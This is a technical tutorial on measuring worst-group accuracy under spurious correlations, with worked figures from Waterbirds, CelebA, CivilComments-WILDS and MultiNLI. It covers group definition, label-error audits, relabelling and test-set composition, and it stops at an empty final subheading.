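# How to build test sets that measure worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

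## What worst-group accuracy measures and why ordinary test sets measure it badly

To measure the worst-group accuracy of a classifier, a model that assigns labels to examples, an evaluator divides the test examples into groups, computes the accuracy on each group and reports the lowest figure. Researchers use it mainly to catch classifiers that have learned a *spurious correlation*, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and can fail elsewhere.

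The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, because the birds were pasted onto backgrounds in those proportions. A model using only the background could classify 95% of the training images correctly, but it would get every gull in a forest wrong. The background is the *spurious attribute*, the feature that is spuriously correlated with the label.

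Calling the background spurious is a judgement about the task, since birdwatchers reasonably use habitat as evidence. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one with no causal link behind it, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not use it, or using it did harm. All four objections apply to one of their examples, a pneumonia detector that had learned to use a metal token technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays. But some correlations are open to only some of these objections, so anyone building a test set has to decide what the model is supposed to use before defining groups.

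*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out that a spurious attribute in the data does harm only when a model relies on it, which models tend to do when the attribute is easier to learn than the intended features. Worst-group accuracy is an attempt to detect this reliance without inspecting the model's internals, by looking at which groups the errors fall in.

### Groups and the minimum

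A *group* is a subset of the data, usually all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. The table shows the number of training images in each group and the per-group accuracy of an invented classifier used as the running example.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of the invented classifier |
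|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |

The last two are *minority groups*: they are rare in the training data, and the spurious correlation does not hold in them.

Write A(g) for the accuracy on group g, meaning the number of test examples in g that the model classifies correctly, divided by the number of test examples in g. Then

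worst-group accuracy = min over all groups g of A(g)

and the invented classifier scores 60%.

Worst-group accuracy became a standard measure because of a result in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The paper fine-tuned ResNet-50, a common image network, by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary training method that minimizes average loss over the training examples. On Waterbirds, the model reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, it reached 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four groups, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same paper developed group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that minimizes the loss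 of the worst-performing group.

### Why the minimum covers every mixture

Evaluators report the minimum accuracy across groups because nobody knows what mix of groups a deployed model will meet. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) states the usual assumption that training and test data differ in their group proportions.

Suppose the future data contain the groups in shares q(1), q(2) and so on, which add up to 1. The model's accuracy on those data is the weighted average

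q(1)A(1) + q(2)A(2) + … + q(m)A(m).

Replacing every A(g) in this sum with the smallest of them can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged, and because the shares add up to 1, the result is the worst-group accuracy. No mixture can therefore score lower than this, and a mixture made up entirely of the worst group scores exactly this. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument for loss, using the fact that a linear function over all possible mixtures reaches its maximum at a corner, where the mixture contains a single group.

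The invented classifier's accuracy is 83.5% on a test set with equal numbers from the four groups, 70% on one split evenly between landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and 60% on one containing only waterbirds on land. No other mix of the groups gives a lower accuracy.

This property is strong, but it covers only changes in the *proportions* of the groups, not changes in the kinds of images within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested changes within groups, which for Waterbirds meant changing which species made up the minority group. Most of the methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy, and one of them, PDE, dropped by about 34.7% when the minority group shifted. The property also doesn't cover groups that nobody defined. If the invented classifier gets 90% of gulls on land right and 30% of grebes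 on land, its accuracy on future data full of grebes on land will fall well below the supposed floor of 60%.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure precision. Every group in Waterbirds contains a single label, so accuracy on a group is the model's recall, such as the fraction of waterbirds on land that it calls waterbirds. Precision is the fraction of the images it calls waterbirds that really are waterbirds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets for *Change is Hard* and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which could be a bad trade for a medical screening model.

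A model's uncertainty estimates can also be reliable on average but not for every group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied models that return a set of possible labels, built to contain the true one 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group corrected most of this shortfall under every training method they tried, including those designed to raise worst-group accuracy.

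A low score also doesn't prove that the spurious attribute caused the errors. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) note in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that groups in real data can differ in other ways, such as some having more wrong labels than others.

### Neighbouring measures

Papers report several other numbers beside worst-group accuracy, under names that overlap. The invented classifier shows how far apart they can be.

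| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Adjusted average accuracy: group accuracies weighted by training share | 96.9% |
| Average accuracy on a test set with the training ratio of landbirds to waterbirds, each split evenly between backgrounds | 86.7% |
| Average accuracy with all four groups weighted equally | 83.5% |
| Accuracy on the two minority groups pooled | about 75% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% |
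| Gap between adjusted average and worst group | 36.9 points |
| Gap between best and worst group | 39 points |

*Average accuracy* is the fraction of test examples that the model gets right, so it depends on the mix of groups in the test set. *Adjusted average accuracy* removes that dependence by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues reported an adjusted average of 97.3% for Waterbirds because their test set had a different mix from their training set. *ViG-Bias* (2024) uses the term in the same way. Yang and colleagues, however, use "adjusted accuracy" for the average over equally weighted groups, which is 13 points lower for the invented classifier.

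The choice of weights can change what a graph appears to show. *DRoP* (2024), a study of training on reduced datasets, plotted average accuracy on Waterbirds with each group weighted by its share of the training data. This average fell rapidly as the dataset shrank. Because it depends heavily on the two majority groups, *DRoP* also plotted the unweighted fraction of test images classified correctly.

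*NeuronTune* (2025) lists ERM on Waterbirds at 97.3% average and 72.6% worst-group accuracy, while *SAGE* (2026) lists it at 90.8% and 73.2%. The worst-group accuracies are within a point of each other, but the averages differ by 6.5 points. Weighting the groups differently in the average could by itself produce a gap that large, so comparing averages across papers is unsafe unless both state their weights.

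*Minority-group accuracy* is the accuracy on examples where the spurious correlation fails. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) uses it as its main measure. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) defines worst-group accuracy first in this way and then as the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group. For a model trained by ERM, the two definitions often cover the same examples. But minority-group accuracy pools the minority groups, which hides the weaker one, as in the table. The worst group also need not be a minority group, especially after training that favours rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues pushed group DRO too far towards the rare groups on Waterbirds, accuracy improved on waterbirds on land at the expense of landbirds on land.

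The *gap* also comes in two versions. *NeuronTune* subtracts worst-group accuracy from average accuracy, which gives ERM a gap of 24.7 points on Waterbirds and 48.4 on CelebA. Others might subtract worst-group accuracy from best-group accuracy. Neither version is enough alone, because a model that gets 60% on every group has a gap of zero.

Worst-group accuracy shows only the lowest group accuracy, so it can hide poor performance on other groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) observes that ERM does poorly on several groups. Printing all the group accuracies takes a few lines and avoids most of the confusion above.

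### How the ERM score has moved since

ERM can score higher than the 60.0% in the founding paper. A wider search over training settings in the same paper brought it to 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, and Yang and colleagues later got 69.1% and 57.6%. Better starting features help a lot. *$A^2$* (2026) reports Waterbirds worst-group accuracy for classifiers built on DINOv2, a family of image models that learn without labels, ranging from 72.7% with the smallest model to 92.8% with the largest.

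Recent papers still report low worst-group accuracy. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trained by ERM on top of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, and got 73.9% on the worst group at the usual 95% correlation. When the correlation in the training data was 100%, which left no minority-group examples to train on, worst-group accuracy fell to 18.7%. On CelebA, *SAGE* (2026) reports 44.6% worst-group accuracy for ERM, compared with an average accuracy of 95.5%.

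### Training, validation and test sets

The *training set* is used to fit the model, to determine which groups count as minorities, and to set the weights in the adjusted average. Accuracy on the training set is almost useless for measuring worst-group performance on new data. On Waterbirds, the ERM model scored 100% on the worst group of the training set but 60.0% on the worst group of the test set, because it had fitted every training image, including the rare ones.

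Researchers use the *validation set* to make choices such as how strongly to regularize a model or when to stop training. Sagawa and colleagues stopped at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They had balanced the backgrounds in that set too, but they warn that most people instead split the validation set off from the training data, where the rare groups are just as rare and tuning on them is noisier. Some methods also train on the validation set. Deep feature reweighting, for example, refits the last layer of a network on group-balanced validation data.

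The *test set* is only for the final measurement. If someone uses it to choose between models, it becomes a second validation set, and the chosen model's score on it will tend to be too high. The test examples need group labels so that the evaluator can compute the lowest group accuracy, but the model is not given these labels.

### Ten examples in a thousand

People usually make a test set by drawing examples at random from the same source as the training data. This works well for measuring average accuracy but badly for measuring accuracy on a rare group. If a group makes up 1% of the source and the test set has 1,000 examples, only about 10 will come from that group, and each one will change the group's measured accuracy by about 10 percentage points. With exactly 10 examples, a model whose true accuracy on the group is 60% will score 40% or lower, or 80% or higher, about one time in three.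 These swings barely affect the average, since getting all 10 right instead of all 10 wrong raises it by only one percentage point.

In a random test set, 990 of the examples add little information about worst-group accuracy, which is the noisiest estimate the set provides.

In several datasets, the smallest group makes up only about 1% of the training data or less. Yang and colleagues report 1.2% for Waterbirds, 0.9% for CelebA and 0.7% for CivilComments, a set of internet comments that models sort into toxic and non-toxic. The share is 0.3% in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, which would put about three examples from that group in a random sample of 1,000.

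If the Waterbirds test set of 5,794 images had kept the training proportions, it would have held about 68 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues split the backgrounds evenly instead, explaining that the rare groups would otherwise have had too few samples for an accurate estimate. They could do this only because they made the images themselves. For CelebA, they had to use the blond men in the official test set.

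## Choosing the groups and labelling them

Test-set builders have to define the groups and assign each test example to one before they can count the examples in a rare group. Mistakes in these assignments are easy to overlook, and a few dozen in a small group can change worst-group accuracy more than a new training method does.

### From a suspicion to a set of groups

The evaluator starts with an attribute that a model might use but shouldn't. Failures of earlier models often suggest one. For example, researchers found that toxic-comment classifiers tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain demographic groups, so the mention of a group became the suspected attribute.

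It is usually best to define groups by both the attribute and the label. Grouping by background alone would mix waterbirds over water, where the shortcut helps, with landbirds over water, where it hurts. With the four Waterbirds groups in their training proportions, the invented classifier would get 98.4% of the images over land right and 92.8% of those over water. Its worst-group accuracy would then be 92.8%, compared with 60% when the groups also take the label into account.

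Crossing isn't always practical. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data, includes satellite images from five world regions, labelled with 62 categories of building and land use. Crossing region with category would give 310 groups, so *WILDS* scores each region as a whole. On images from 2016 onwards, its ERM model had an accuracy of 53.0% on average and 32.3% in Africa. Part of that gap may come from a difference in labels, because the African images contain far more single residential units and far fewer recreational facilities than the others.

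How finely to divide the data depends mostly on the number and size of the resulting groups. The number of groups is the number of labels multiplied by the number of values of each attribute. A binary label and one binary attribute give 2 × 2 = 4 groups, while five binary attributes give 2 × 2⁵ = 64 with the same label. The groups also become very unequal in size. If each of the five attributes is present in 10% of examples, independently of the others, all five occur together in one example in 100,000, and those examples are further divided by label.

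Splitting a group can lower the true worst-group accuracy but never raise it, because the group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts. Random sampling error in the smaller groups pushes the measured minimum down further. A score over 64 groups is therefore not comparable with a score over four, even for the same model on the same images.

Letting groups overlap keeps them larger. The evaluator crosses each attribute separately with the label, so an example with three of the attributes counts in three groups. With five attributes and a binary label, this gives 10 groups if only examples that have an attribute form groups, whereas crossing all five attributes with one another and the label gives 64. The overlapping groups don't measure accuracy on specific combinations of attributes.

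### CivilComments-WILDS

Koh and colleagues built CivilComments-WILDS with overlapping groups. The dataset contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least 10 crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and a majority vote decided the label. Crowdworkers also recorded which of eight identities each comment mentioned. These are the identities of the people mentioned, and the dataset does not identify who wrote the comments.

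Eight identities and two labels give 16 groups. The table shows each group's size in the test set and a model's accuracy on that group. Koh and colleagues trained the model with group DRO to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Accuracy | Toxic comments | Accuracy | Accuracy on both together |
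|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 88.4% | 2,203 | 75.1% | 86% |
| Female | 14,179 | 90.0% | 2,270 | 73.7% | 88% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 76.0% | 1,216 | 73.7% | 75% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 92.6% | 1,260 | 69.2% | 90% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 80.7% | 1,627 | 72.1% | 79% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 87.4% | 520 | 72.0% | 85% |
| Black | 3,335 | 72.2% | 1,537 | 79.6% | 75% |
| White | 5,723 | 73.4% | 2,246 | 78.8% | 75% |

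The model's worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, at 69.2% accuracy. If the groups weren't split by label, comments mentioning Christians would look like its best group, at 90%. Non-toxic comments mentioning Christians outnumber toxic ones by almost ten to one, so errors on the toxic ones have little effect on the combined accuracy.

The split also separates two kinds of failure that matter differently to a moderator. When toxic and harmless comments are combined, the model's accuracy is 75% both on comments mentioning Black people and on comments mentioning LGBTQ people. But in the first group it mainly fails by flagging harmless comments, while in the second it is slightly worse at catching toxic ones.

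To get groups of a usable size, Koh and colleagues merged five rare categories of sexual orientation and gender into the LGBTQ identity, and put Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious mentions into "other religions". They dropped psychiatric or mental illness because it had too little data, noting that accuracy on it had seemed higher than on the other groups, so it was unlikely to be the worst group anyway. They also tripled the test set by moving articles into it from the original training data. Each remaining identity then had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. The smallest group, toxic comments mentioning other religions, has 520, and would have had roughly 173 in a test set a third of the size.

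That group turned out to matter. An ERM model got 92.2% on average but 57.4% on toxic comments mentioning other religions.

Merging groups can hide low accuracy on a subgroup. Suppose a tenth of the non-toxic LGBTQ comments mention transgender people, and a model gets 40% of those right and 80% of the rest. Its accuracy on the merged group is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76%, which is the figure in the table. A reader can't tell from that figure whether the model gets 76% on every kind of comment in the group or does much worse on some.

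The 16 overlapping groups have 71,854 members in total, counting a comment once for each group it belongs to. The test set has 133,782 comments, so at least 46% of them belong to no group. The guarantee that no mixture of groups scores below the worst one doesn't cover those comments. It also doesn't cover comments that mention two identities at once, on which a model may do worse than on either identity as a whole. Crossing all eight identities with one another and with the label would give 512 groups. Koh and colleagues trained a model on all 512, and it performed much like their other group DRO models, but they considered accuracy on such combinations hard to estimate from this dataset. They suggest using templates to write comments for the rare combinations.

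A test set should also include groups not used in training. Koh and colleagues trained further models using four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people, because non-toxic comments mentioning Black people had the lowest accuracy among the non-toxic groups. Accuracy rose slightly on those four groups but fell on some others, including non-toxic comments mentioning LGBTQ people. Testing only on the four training groups would not have revealed these drops.

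### When nobody has labelled the attribute

If the attribute is known but unlabelled, the cheapest remedy is to label only the test set. A classifier can search a large pool for likely members of a rare group, but people should check what it finds, for reasons shown in the arithmetic below.

Finding the groups is harder when the spurious attribute is unknown. Most discovery methods use the mistakes of a model that relies on a shortcut. The model gets examples wrong when the shortcut doesn't hold, so its mistakes help identify the minority groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier approaches. One clusters a model's internal representations of the examples. Another trains two networks, each on half of the data, and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the other half. A third clusters heatmaps of the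 pixels that influenced each prediction.

Their own method, the neural classification tree, sends the training examples a model gets right down an "easy" branch and those it gets wrong down a "hard" one. It then trains a separate classifier for each branch and can repeat the split. To explain why the hard branch should collect minority examples, they let ρ be the share of examples in which the attribute agrees with the label, and ε the chance that the model's prediction departs from the attribute. The model then errs on a share ε of the majority examples and a share 1 − ε of the minority ones, so the minority share among its errors is

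(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

Taking ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 for Waterbirds gives a minority share of 0.049 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 72%, compared with only 5% in the full data.

The value of ε matters a lot, though. It describes a model that follows the background 98% of the time and so gets almost every minority example wrong. The invented classifier gets most minority examples right, and at the training proportions, minority examples would make up only about 40% of its errors. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but only 47% of one minority group in a skin-lesion dataset. Groups this impure are useful for working out what the attribute might be, but they are too impure to use as test groups unless someone checks them first.

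The evaluator also cannot score the model on the examples that revealed the group. If the group is simply the model's errors, the model's accuracy on it is 0% by definition. A milder version of the problem remains if the group is defined by a pattern someone found in the errors. Among 100 random errors, some feature, such as birds facing left, will be more common than usual. Accuracy on left-facing birds in the set those errors came from will then be low, even if the model has no trouble with left-facing birds in general. Comparisons with other models will also be unfair, because the group was chosen using one model's chance errors and not theirs.

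The remedy is to turn the pattern into a rule that doesn't mention the model's errors, such as "landbirds over water", and then apply it unchanged to new examples. If the weakness is real, it will show up there too.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose that a share e of the binary labels in a test set is wrong, and that the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. The prediction matches the recorded label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since with two labels two mistakes agree. If the model's true accuracy is a, then

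measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a fraction e = 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. A true accuracy of 60% is measured as 59%, and a perfect model scores 95%. Good models lose the most accuracy, and the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If e is known, the true accuracy is (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

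Label error rates that differ between groups can also make one group look worst when the model is equally accurate on all of them. A model with a true accuracy of 90% on two groups scores 88.4% on the group where 2% of the labels are wrong and 82% on the group where 10% are. Koh and colleagues raise this possibility for CivilComments, since annotators may disagree more often about comments mentioning some identities than others.

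The formula fails when the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, because wrong labels can then raise the score. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) corrected CelebA's labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. About 21% of the "false" labels they sampled were wrong, against 1.6% of the "true" ones. Four networks that they trained on the original labels scored about 94% against the original test labels but only 85% to 86% against the corrected ones. Some of that drop comes from the more detailed definition they wrote for the corrected labels. They conclude that cleaning only the test labels is counter-productive. That may be true for training, but the lower score is a more informative measurement because it counts the mistakes the networks learned from the original labels.

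Another weakness of defining groups by label and attribute is that a wrong label puts an example in the wrong group. At the same error rate, far more examples move from a large group into a small one than the reverse. CelebA's test set has 7,535 men labelled as not blond and 180 labelled as blond. If annotators had wrongly tagged 1% of the dark-haired men as blond, about 75 of the 180 "blond men" would have dark hair. A perfect classifier would score 58% on the group, because its correct answers for those 75 would be marked wrong. A model with 60% accuracy on real blond men and 99% on dark-haired men would score 35%. If annotators had instead tagged 1% of the blond men as not blond, only one or two images would move, with no visible effect on the large group's accuracy.

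Let c be the share of examples in a labelled group that belong to another group, a the accuracy on the group's real members, and b the accuracy on the group the misplaced examples came from. If the *label* is wrong, the measured accuracy is (1 − c)a + c(1 − b), which is usually too low. If the *attribute* is wrong, as with a blond woman tagged as a man, the measured accuracy is (1 − c)a + cb, which is usually too high because the misplaced examples come from a group on which the shortcut works.

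### Audits of CelebA and Waterbirds

CelebA has 202,599 images with 40 attributes each. A professional labelling company supplied the attribute values, but CelebA's creators did not publish how the company assigned them or how accurate they were.

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two labellers disagreed on 101 images for blond hair and 23 for male. The researchers required 95% agreement before estimating an attribute's error rate, so they gave no rate for blond hair. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, whose labels should match. The blond label differed in 112 pairs and the male label in 12. If the two copies in a pair are equally and independently likely to be mislabelled, the error rate for blond hair is about 1.1%, close to the hypothetical 1% above.

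Their figures for baldness show this contamination. Of the images labelled bald, 43.4% were mislabelled, compared with 0.41% of those labelled not bald. Only about 3% of images are labelled bald, so wrongly labelling little more than 1% of all images as bald was enough to produce the higher error rate.

Dark-haired men probably make up well under the hypothetical 42% of the blond-men group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that group DRO gets 89.3% accuracy on its worst CelebA group. With 42% of the blond men's hair labels wrong, a model could score that high only if it had learned to reproduce the errors.

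Wrong gender labels are a more serious worry. Wu and colleagues judged 4.2% of the images labelled male to be wrong. At that rate, about 324 women in the test set would be labelled as men. About a fifth of the women in the test set are blond, so if the same is true of the mislabelled ones, about 66 of the 180 "blond men" are women. A model with 60% accuracy on real blond men and 95% on blond women would then score about 73% on this group. The estimate is rough because the 4.2% comes from 21 errors in 500 images, and the audit does not break those errors down by hair colour. One person could count the mislabelled images among the 180 in an afternoon.

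Other audits looked at all 40 attributes together. Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, found at least one wrong label in 15 of 100 random images and estimated that more than 30,000 images in the dataset had a labelling error. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) puts the share at a third or more. The two may have differed in how they treated ambiguous attributes such as pointy noses. Neither figure is a good guide to the error rate for hair colour or gender, because with 40 attributes, an error rate of 1% on each would leave a third of images with at least one mistake. Researchers still use the labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) builds a blond-hair task from them but warns that they are inconsistent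 and partly inaccurate.

The known label errors in Waterbirds affect particular species. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that three landbirds, the Western Wood Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, were labelled as waterbirds, which they attributed to similar species names. After they corrected these labels and removed images whose background photograph already contained another bird, ERM reached 80.8% accuracy on its worst group, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The corrections probably don't explain the whole difference, since other researchers have got about 70% from ERM on the original labels.

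*Mitigating Spurious Correlation* provides a cleaner comparison. Group DRO scored 91.7% on its species-shifted version of Waterbirds and 90.6% on the original, although the shifted version should have been harder. This happened because the researchers had corrected the labels of the three mislabelled species only in the shifted version. With the same corrections made to the original, group DRO scored 94.1% there, higher than on the shifted version, as expected. Even this comparison mixes two effects, because the corrections improved the training labels as well as the test labels.

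Neither paper counts the mislabelled images, but the test set has 5,794 images of 200 species, or about 29 per species, so three species account for about 87 images. Half of these would be over land and would make up 6% or 7% of the waterbirds-on-land group. Many methods for raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds differ by less than that.

The errors have persisted since they were discovered. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) had listed all three species among 36 seabirds, and the species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks them as waterbirds. Anyone who downloads Waterbirds should check which version they have and report it with their results.

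Errors in the attribute labels can also hide the spurious correlation. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) proposes a measure for detecting whether a benchmark contains such a correlation, and modifies datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA. The measure became less able to detect the correlation as a larger share of the attribute labels was randomly flipped.

### Relabelling a small group

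A group of 180 images is small enough for people to check every one. The procedure below is a reasonable way to do this and borrows several steps from Wu and colleagues.

1. Write down what the label and the attribute mean, including the awkward cases. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about eyeglasses on only three images, and in all three the glasses were on top of the person's head. Decide in advance where light brown hair stops and blond begins.
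2. Have two people label every image in the small group independently, without seeing the old labels or any model's predictions. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer. Wu and colleagues needed it for 797 images in which something hid the mouth.
3. Have the two settle their disagreements together, and record how many there were. If they disagreed on 10% of the images, a difference of two points between models on that group means little.
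4. Search the neighbouring large groups for members of the small group that ended up there by mistake. Checking only the small group removes intruders but never recovers the missing.
5. Label a random sample from the large groups as well, to estimate how many errors the search missed.
6. Fix the new labels before scoring any model, publish them, and report scores on both the old and new versions.

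The search in step 4 can use Thyagarajan and colleagues' method for ranking images by how suspicious their labels look. A classifier gives each image a probability p that an attribute is present. The label's score is p if the recorded label is "present" and 1 − p if it is "absent", so a low score means the classifier gives the recorded label a low probability. The classifier must not have trained on the image it is scoring, because it may have memorized a wrong label. When they combined the scores for all 40 CelebA attributes, 67 of the 100 most suspicious images had a wrong label, compared with 15 in 100 among randomly chosen images. For a test set with one label and one attribute, it makes sense to rank images by the scores for those two alone.

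The ranking should come from a classifier that isn't among the models under test. If people review only the images that one model got wrong, every binary label they change turns one of that model's errors into a correct answer, so its score can only go up.

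## Deciding the mix of groups in the test set

The test-set builder has to decide how many examples to take from each group. This mix doesn't change a model's true worst-group accuracy, but it determines how precisely the test measures it and changes nearly every other figure people compute from the same set.

### Four possible mixes

Drawing test examples at random from the source gives the *natural proportions*. Unweighted accuracy then estimates the accuracy users would see, as long as future data resemble the source. A random sample also shows how common each group is, unlike a set with chosen group sizes. But it contains few examples from rare groups. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds whose validation set keeps the training proportions. Only 13 of that set's 1,199 images are waterbirds on land, compared with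 133 in the official validation set.

The alternative is a *stratified test set*, in which the builder fixes the number of examples from each group in advance. One option is to balance the attribute within each label, so that half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds are over water. The background then carries no information about the label. Keeping the original ratio of landbirds to waterbirds makes the set closer to the source but leaves the less common label with smaller groups.

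Equal group sizes are a sensible default when nobody knows which group a future model will do worst on, and they also balance the labels. With natural data, though, the rarest group limits the size of the whole set. Trimming every group in the CelebA test set to match its 180 blond men would leave 720 of the 19,962 images and would not improve the estimate for blond men.

For natural data, it usually makes more sense to take a random sample and then add extra members of the rare groups from the same source. If the builder records which examples were added, the random sample can still be used on its own to get unbiased estimates of each group's share and of average accuracy.

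The table shows how the choice of mix affects the measured accuracy of the invented classifier, which gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. It also shows two rules that ignore the bird.

| | Natural proportions | Attribute balanced within each label | All groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier, plain average accuracy | 96.9% | 86.8% | 83.5% |
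| Invented classifier, precision on waterbirds | 94% | 68% | 88% |
| Accuracy of going by the background alone | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of always answering "landbird" | 77% | 78% | 50% |

Readers are most likely to be misled by the precision figures. In the natural mix, 94% of the images that the classifier calls waterbirds are waterbirds, but only 68% are when the attribute is balanced within each label. Precision drops because the balanced mix contains far more landbirds over water, and the classifier mistakes a fifth of those for waterbirds. Anyone who reports precision from a stratified set has to reweight the groups first.

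### How Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI got their groups

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in five steps:

1. They started with the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, in which each photograph has a species label and a mask marking the bird's pixels.
2. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.
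3. They cut out each bird with its mask and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.
4. They kept the bird collection's official division into training and test images, and moved a random 20% of the training images into a validation set.
5. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they split each label evenly between the two backgrounds.

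They could even out the backgrounds "because we control the generation process", but they didn't make all four groups equal. The official test images include only 1,284 waterbirds, so making the groups equal while using each bird once would have meant discarding 3,226 of the 4,510 landbirds.

They could not choose the mix of groups in CelebA, so they kept the official split. Its test set has almost the same group proportions as its training set, and blond men make up 0.9% of both.

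Each MultiNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The spurious attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", because crowdworkers often used these words to write contradictions. In the training data, 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. But only 7% of the training examples contain a negation word, and Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance rather than spurious correlation.

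The official MultiNLI split puts about 90% of the examples in a training set, 5% in a public development set and 5% in a test set. Researchers can use the test set only through online leaderboards, which don't show accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development sets, shuffled them, and divided them into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They made the validation and test sets larger than usual "to accurately estimate performance on rare groups".

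*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes for all three datasets.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
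| | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |

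The new MultiNLI split keeps the natural proportions and contains 886 entailments with negation because it is so large. A random twentieth of the pooled examples would have contained about 150. The larger split took away almost half of the training data, and its scores are not comparable with the official leaderboard.

Sagawa and colleagues could have done the same with CelebA. A 50-20-30 split of its 1,749 photographs of blond men would have put about 525 in the test set instead of 180. But CelebA has many photographs of the same people, so a purely random split would have put some celebrities in both the training and test sets.

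Papers that name the same dataset don't always use the same test set, so the group counts are worth checking before comparing scores. Le and colleagues tested on a different split of CelebA, with 32,554 test images and 285 blond men. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) uses a version of MultiNLI that merges entailment with neutral and has 50,000 training examples, half from each of the two remaining labels.

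### Getting an average out of a balanced test set

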